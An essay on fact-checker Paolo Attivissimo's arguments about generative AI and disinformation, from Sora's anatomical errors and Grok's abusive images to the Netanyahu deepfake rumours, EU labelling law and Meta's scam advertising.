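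The gymnast is more interesting as a clue to how the generator works. Das attributed the errors to next-frame prediction, in which the program predicts each frame from those before it. That would explain why mistakes build up. If a leg passes behind the body for a few frames, the program has to predict where it will reappear, and if it gets this wrong, it bases the next frames on the mistake.

Sora's developers describe a different process in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They say their kind of model removes noise step by step, like an image generator, but from all the frames together rather than frame by frame. It handles the clip as small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time.

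So the trouble probably comes more from what the model has learned about bodies than from a chain of bad guesses. It was trained on a great deal of footage and can make each block look like part of a gymnast, but it has no built-in skeleton that keeps two legs attached at the hips for the length of the clip. When someone sits and talks, the limbs barely move and the blocks are easy to reconcile. In a somersault, the limbs blur, overlap and swap sides within a fraction of a second, and several arrangements of arms and legs may fit the blur about equally well. Tom's Guide's *365 days later I tried to recreate the nightmare fuel AI video* adds that most models get little sense of depth from flat training footage, which makes such movements even harder.

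Tom's Guide repeated the gymnastics test about a year after the craze and found the problem only partly solved. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) tested dance instead, using Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. In about a third of the clips, the dancer's appearance changed between frames and movements or limbs were abnormal. These errors were much rarer and milder than in the same journalists' first tests in late 2024. Both newer tests are now about a year old, a long time for video generators.

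Even an error rate of one in three would not protect viewers much, because a forger can throw away the bad clips. If each attempt independently has a two in three chance of producing a clean clip, three attempts give a 96% chance of at least one. Das picked out his gymnast because she was grotesque, whereas someone trying to deceive people would have deleted the clip and tried again. A convincing somersault is therefore no longer much evidence that a camera filmed it, although a detached head is still excellent evidence that a video is synthetic.

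### Google's demonstration and Grok's abusive images

Attivissimo did not need to look for visual flaws in two of his other cases. One was the Gemini video that Google presented on 6 December 2023. His post calling it a fake had reached the Nexa mailing list by the morning of 9 December. The video seemed to show Gemini following live action and speech, but according to Google's own technical account, it was given still pictures and written prompts. Checking the frames for odd hands or shadows would not have helped, because the deception was in the editing. Attivissimo added that this AI business, especially where chatbots were concerned, smelled increasingly of speculation.

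The more recent case concerns Grok, the AI system on Elon Musk's social network X. According to Rephonic's summary of an episode from around January 2026, Attivissimo said that Grok lacked the restrictions of other image generators and that thousands of users were using it to create images of violence and abuse, mostly of women and minors. In a headline of 23 January, the Italian technology publication Key4biz put the number of sexualised images at 3 million in a few days.

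Attivissimo (2023) had already covered this kind of harm in his episode of 30 June 2023. He said that the sheer number of software-generated images of child abuse was overwhelming the people trying to stem them. He also reported that identity scams based on synthetic images, which until then had only been feared, were under way.

Fact-checking does little for the victims of the Grok images. Such a picture humiliates the person it shows even if everyone who sees it knows it is synthetic, as the people who ask for it already do. It is more useful to establish who made the picture and which company's software they used, because prosecutors and regulators need that information. By 4 February 2026, Key4biz was reporting investigations of X in France and Britain, and a summons for Musk to testify in Paris.

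## What Attivissimo says generative AI changes for fact-checkers

Attivissimo's main argument about generative AI, which he made in his Midjourney episode of March 2023, is that it reduces the skill, time or money needed to fake a photograph. He said people have faked photographs almost since photography began, and each new technology has made it easier.

### How faking a photograph became cheap

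Attivissimo starts with two famous pictures, which he dates to about 1860, in which forgers put the heads of Abraham Lincoln and General Ulysses Grant on other men's bodies. The date is too early for the second picture, since Grant became a general only during the Civil War, but this doesn't affect the argument. Stalin and Mao later had their staff edit people who had fallen from favour out of official photographs. Such work took time and talent and left traces that even an untrained eye could spot, so few people could support a false story with a picture.

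Digital editing made forgery easier, but a careful viewer could still notice parts with different resolutions, shadows pointing the wrong way or people in unnatural poses. Good fakes remained expensive enough that hoaxers settled for real photographs taken out of context. These were rather bland and generic because the hoaxer had to use whatever already existed. A reverse image search could also find where they came from.

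According to Attivissimo, the first image generators and deepfake programs made fakes more realistic, but convincing ones were still hard to produce. A good deepfake needed computing power and a collection of pictures of the person, and the generators' pictures had obvious flaws. Midjourney 5 removed that obstacle. A hoaxer could now generate a picture of exactly the event he wanted to fake, for instance to discredit a political opponent, and a fact-checker would have no original to find.

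Attivissimo called Midjourney 5 the "definitive democratisation" of disinformation. He expected a cottage industry open to anyone with minimal computer skills, because ChatGPT could write any number of articles to go with the pictures, and advertisements on the page would bring in money.

Other fact-checkers thought much the same that spring. Zagni and Canetta wrote in *Generative AI marks the beginning of a new era for disinformation* that the supply of visual fakes was now potentially endless. With chatbots, they worried less about the quantity of false content than about its distribution, because a chatbot can give a false answer privately to one user and no fact-checker will see it.

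Later cases fit the cost argument well. In Kulturzentrum Toblach's *Intelligenza artificiale e disinformazione*, Virginia Padovese gives the example of someone who had AI generate and run an entire propaganda website for $105. In March 2026, Copeland of BBC Verify reported that online creators were making money from AI-generated videos and satellite images of the US-Israeli war with Iran. The fakes had hundreds of millions of views in total, and an expert told him that work which once required professional video production now took minutes.

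Fake accounts can also earn money from sales, not only from advertising. The 2026 Università di Teramo lecture *Storia dei media nell'era digitale* describes Jessica Foster, supposedly an American soldier and Trump supporter, who gained over a million Instagram followers in four months. Her account led to a page selling photographs of feet, and some customers reportedly paid more than $100 for a single post. The Washington Post noticed inconsistencies in the pictures and found nobody by that name in army records.

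### The liar's dividend and Netanyahu's fingers

Attivissimo said in 2023 that Midjourney 5 gave a perfect excuse to anyone photographed doing something embarrassing or illegal, because they could sow doubt just by calling the picture computer-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. A photograph is good evidence partly because it is hard to fake, so once anyone can make a picture of an arrest that never happened, a picture of a real arrest is weaker evidence.

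He also saw a good side to it. Someone blackmailed with intimate photographs could dismiss them as synthetic, even if they are real. This might help with an employer or relatives who would rather believe the denial. It helps less with the humiliation, and a blackmailer who has no real photographs can now generate some. Blackmailers also don't seem to have given up. According to the Italian site Creatori di Futuro, an American child protection centre received more than 546,000 reports of online enticement in 2024, a category that includes sexual blackmail. That was 192% more than in 2023, though the figure doesn't separate cases involving AI.

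In March 2026 the same sort of doubt made it hard for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to prove he was alive. JTA's *Is Netanyahu dead?* traces the claims of his death to Iranian state media. PolitiFact described how social media users then collected signs that seemed to support the claims. Two American envoys had cancelled a visit planned for 10 March, and Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting the next day.

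On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference since the war began. In one screenshot he seemed to have six fingers on a hand, and some users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, wrote for PolitiFact that a closer look showed five fingers on each hand and that several news outlets had reported on the briefing.

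The news reports are better evidence because they don't depend on how anyone interprets a blurred hand. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames, and a doubter needs only one in which a moving hand looks wrong. Counting fingers was useful advice for spotting synthetic photographs in early 2023, but by 2026 so many people knew it that it was being used to cast doubt on genuine video.

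Netanyahu replied on 15 March by posting a video of himself having coffee. Il Sole 24 Ore's *"Me dead?": Netanyahu publishes video while having coffee at café* (2026) reported it as an answer both to the rumour of his death and to the claim that his recent appearances were synthetic. Some people promptly called the coffee video synthetic too. On 16 March, three days after PolitiFact had addressed the six fingers, an AI-written entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), listed the videos as suspected deepfakes. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, partly blamed faulty AI tools and misapplied forensic techniques for the failure of three videos to settle the matter.

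Netanyahu's side had given people some reason for suspicion. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* notes that his official account posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to speak Farsi and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had also found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos for the same purpose. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the lab, says in its *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that the episode "shows that the risk cuts both ways".

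Attivissimo had imagined a guilty person dismissing a real picture as fake, but in this case it was strangers who dismissed the real video, and the man in it could not stop them.

### The June 2023 episode and its critics

Three months after the Midjourney episode, Attivissimo thought several of the predicted dangers were already real. In *Gli orrori annunciati dell'IA diventano realtà. Come reagire?* (2023), he named three: identity fraud with synthetic images, disinformation sites that produced large numbers of falsehoods to earn millions, and synthetic child abuse imagery. He said politicians were considering these problems at their usual slow pace while the personal and social damage was already serious. He wondered whether anyone could do more than repeat a well-deserved "we told you so".

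When a member of the Nexa mailing list shared the opening of the episode, two others objected. Fabio Alemagna said that disinformation had never needed AI and appeared every day in mainstream media too, and that identity theft already affected millions of people a year. He had seen no evidence that either had grown much worse, and asked whether anyone else had any.

Alemagna was more afraid of governments, which might use the technology to fabricate evidence against opponents and human rights activists. A ban for ordinary people wouldn't stop them. He thought the only real defence was for everybody to have the same tools. He compared this to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other because neither would survive a war.

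Giovanni Biscuolo, who writes as "380°", agreed about access but rejected any comparison of software with weapons. He thought that requiring a licence to use such tools would further weaken democracy and participation, and that people also needed the freedom to study how the tools worked. He distrusted the word "disinformation" because he knew of no legal definition and suspected censorship behind it. He said he hadn't listened to the episode and didn't intend to. That makes him a poor critic of Attivissimo in particular, but his objections don't depend on having heard it.

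### What has grown worse since

Alemagna's request for evidence was fair in June 2023, and more evidence is available now. Sicurezza Nazionale's *La disinformazione contro le democrazie liberali*, an Italian government publication, includes a chart of the false stories that EDMO's fact-checking network examined. Cases involving AI rose 107%, from 872 in 2024 to 1,805 in 2025. The chart gives the increase as 52%, apparently from dividing the difference by the 2025 figure.

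The other figures on the chart are more favourable to Alemagna. Stories on the five main topics, which include Ukraine, immigration and climate change, fell from a combined 7,081 to 6,222. If no story appears under two topics, at most 29% of the false stories checked in 2025 involved AI. So AI seems to have replaced older methods in some fakes without increasing the total. But the total isn't a good measure of what is circulating, because fact-checkers can examine only a limited number of stories.

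The older methods still work. In March 2026 social media users posted a photograph of soldiers, claiming that the Lebanese army and Hezbollah had captured towns in northern Israel. PolitiFact ran a reverse image search and found a Reuters photograph of a Hezbollah exercise in May 2023. Other users passed off a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, as part of the war with Iran.

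Sometimes hoaxers combine the old method with the new one by reusing an existing AI-generated video. During an earlier conflict between Iran and Israel, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a video headed "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". According to EDMO, it came from a TikTok account that regularly made AI-generated scenes of destruction as fantasy. The video stayed online after fact-checkers had debunked it. The newspaper didn't need to have a new fake made, and a checker could find the earlier copy, much as with a recycled photograph.

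The objection that nothing had changed is weakest for abuse imagery. Creatori di Futuro quotes figures showing that reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 to 67,000 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for such material, but a fourteenfold rise is hard to explain that way alone.

Alemagna had a point about governments. In January 2026 the US homeland security secretary published a picture of the arrest of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, in which she was not crying. Half an hour later the White House published a picture from the same arrest, altered to show her in tears. The Università di Teramo lecture recounts that a White House communications official defended the altered picture by writing that the memes would continue. In Italy, a politician was behind a November 2025 deepfake that showed the president of Umbria, Stefania Proietti, fleeing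 an angry crowd, according to Creatori di Futuro.

But the White House case doesn't support his remedy. Millions of people already had image generators by then, and this did not deter the White House. The alteration was easy to prove because another official had published the unaltered picture.

It is much harder to show that AI-made fakes change people's opinions. The hundreds of millions of views that Copeland reported include views by people who laughed, doubted or scrolled past. Jessica Foster's paying customers were presumably deceived about whether she existed, not about politics. In the Netanyahu case, many people looking for a sixth finger seem to have already suspected that he was dead. The Teramo lecturer accepts that AI makes fakes easier to produce, but thinks the central question is how they spread and why people are so ready to believe them, a readiness that decades of earlier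 media helped to form.

The International Panel on the Information Environment considers false AI-generated text a bigger threat than deepfakes, according to a report included in a June 2026 digest by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation. Attivissimo mentioned ChatGPT in 2023, but mostly as a source of text to accompany images.

### Labels, filters and home computers

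Attivissimo never had much faith in rules for image generators. In March 2023 he called Midjourney's and TikTok's rules mere recommendations, and he thought that even infallible filters would not be enough as long as people could run generators on home computers. People could even use a program called Dreambooth to train Stable Diffusion to produce false photographs of anyone, if they had enough pictures of that person's face.

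The European Union has since made labelling a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. Generators already on the market were given a few extra months to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, although satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. The separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and lists marking deepfakes as one way to reduce them. According to *The governance of ‘augmented disinformation’*, the two laws complement each other but do not always fit together perfectly.

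The duty to disclose does not cover purely personal use, so it would not have applied to a man who made the Pope picture for fun. Midjourney would have had to mark the file, but a screenshot can remove some kinds of mark. The Act's marking rules also cover free, open-source generators, but someone running one at home can switch the marking off. So Attivissimo's objection still applies to determined forgers. Labels can help more with the careless majority, who use a popular app and have no reason to hide it.

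Biscuolo's objection about freedom is weaker against this law than against a licence, because people may still use, study and modify the programs. He and Attivissimo also agree more than their argument suggests. Neither expected restrictions on the tools to work, and Biscuolo's remedy was a massive dose of "human learning", which takes a lot of effort and time. Attivissimo has offered schools much the same thing for years.

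### From better journalists to different platforms

Attivissimo's remedy in March 2023 was expert, trustworthy people who could use modern tools to check news and pictures, and newsrooms that kept up with the technology. Such people are expensive, while fakes have become cheap to make. The news department at RSI, his broadcaster, told SSR.CORSI that it had no dedicated fact-checking staff and could not offer fact-checking systematically, so its journalists do it when they can. Citizen Lab quotes Fittarelli as saying that verifying everything is "incredibly exhausting", and that not everyone can afford it.

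By late 2025 Attivissimo was paying more attention to the companies that distribute the falsehoods. *Meta incassa 7 miliardi di dollari l’anno da spot-truffa, e lo sa* (Attivissimo, 2025) discusses a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with a high risk of being scams. It blocked advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% sure of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. A high threshold helps protect honest advertisers from being blocked by mistake, but the surcharge also lets Meta earn more from advertisers it suspects. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and it had removed more than 134 million fraudulent items.

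The episode is not specifically about synthetic images, but it adds the cost of reaching victims to his cost argument. One fraudster paid Meta $250,000 for advertisements in which he posed as the Canadian prime minister. If a propaganda site costs $105 to make, a fraudster's main expense may be advertising, which a platform can refuse to sell.

His advice to individuals changed accordingly. In Trento in 2017, he told students that a little attention and five minutes would be enough to check most stories. In 2025, he said that being careful was not enough, because criminals take over people's accounts and use their names to deceive their friends. In his experience, reporting a scam to Meta was very often a waste of time. He suggested installing Mastodon alongside Facebook or Instagram and gradually inviting contacts to move. Mastodon is a social network with no single owner and no algorithm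 that chooses what people see.

In January 2026 he complained that Grok lacked other generators' restrictions. This can be reconciled with his earlier doubts about filters, because a filter that a skilled forger can avoid may still stop thousands of people who would only type a request into an app. He returned to AI on RSI in May 2026, in a broader discussion that included how aware people are when they use it.

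He says moving gradually to Mastodon works for him. He admits that it is harder to ask this of someone whose relatives and customers are all on Facebook. It also doesn't help friends who stay on Facebook and see the next fraudulent advertisement.
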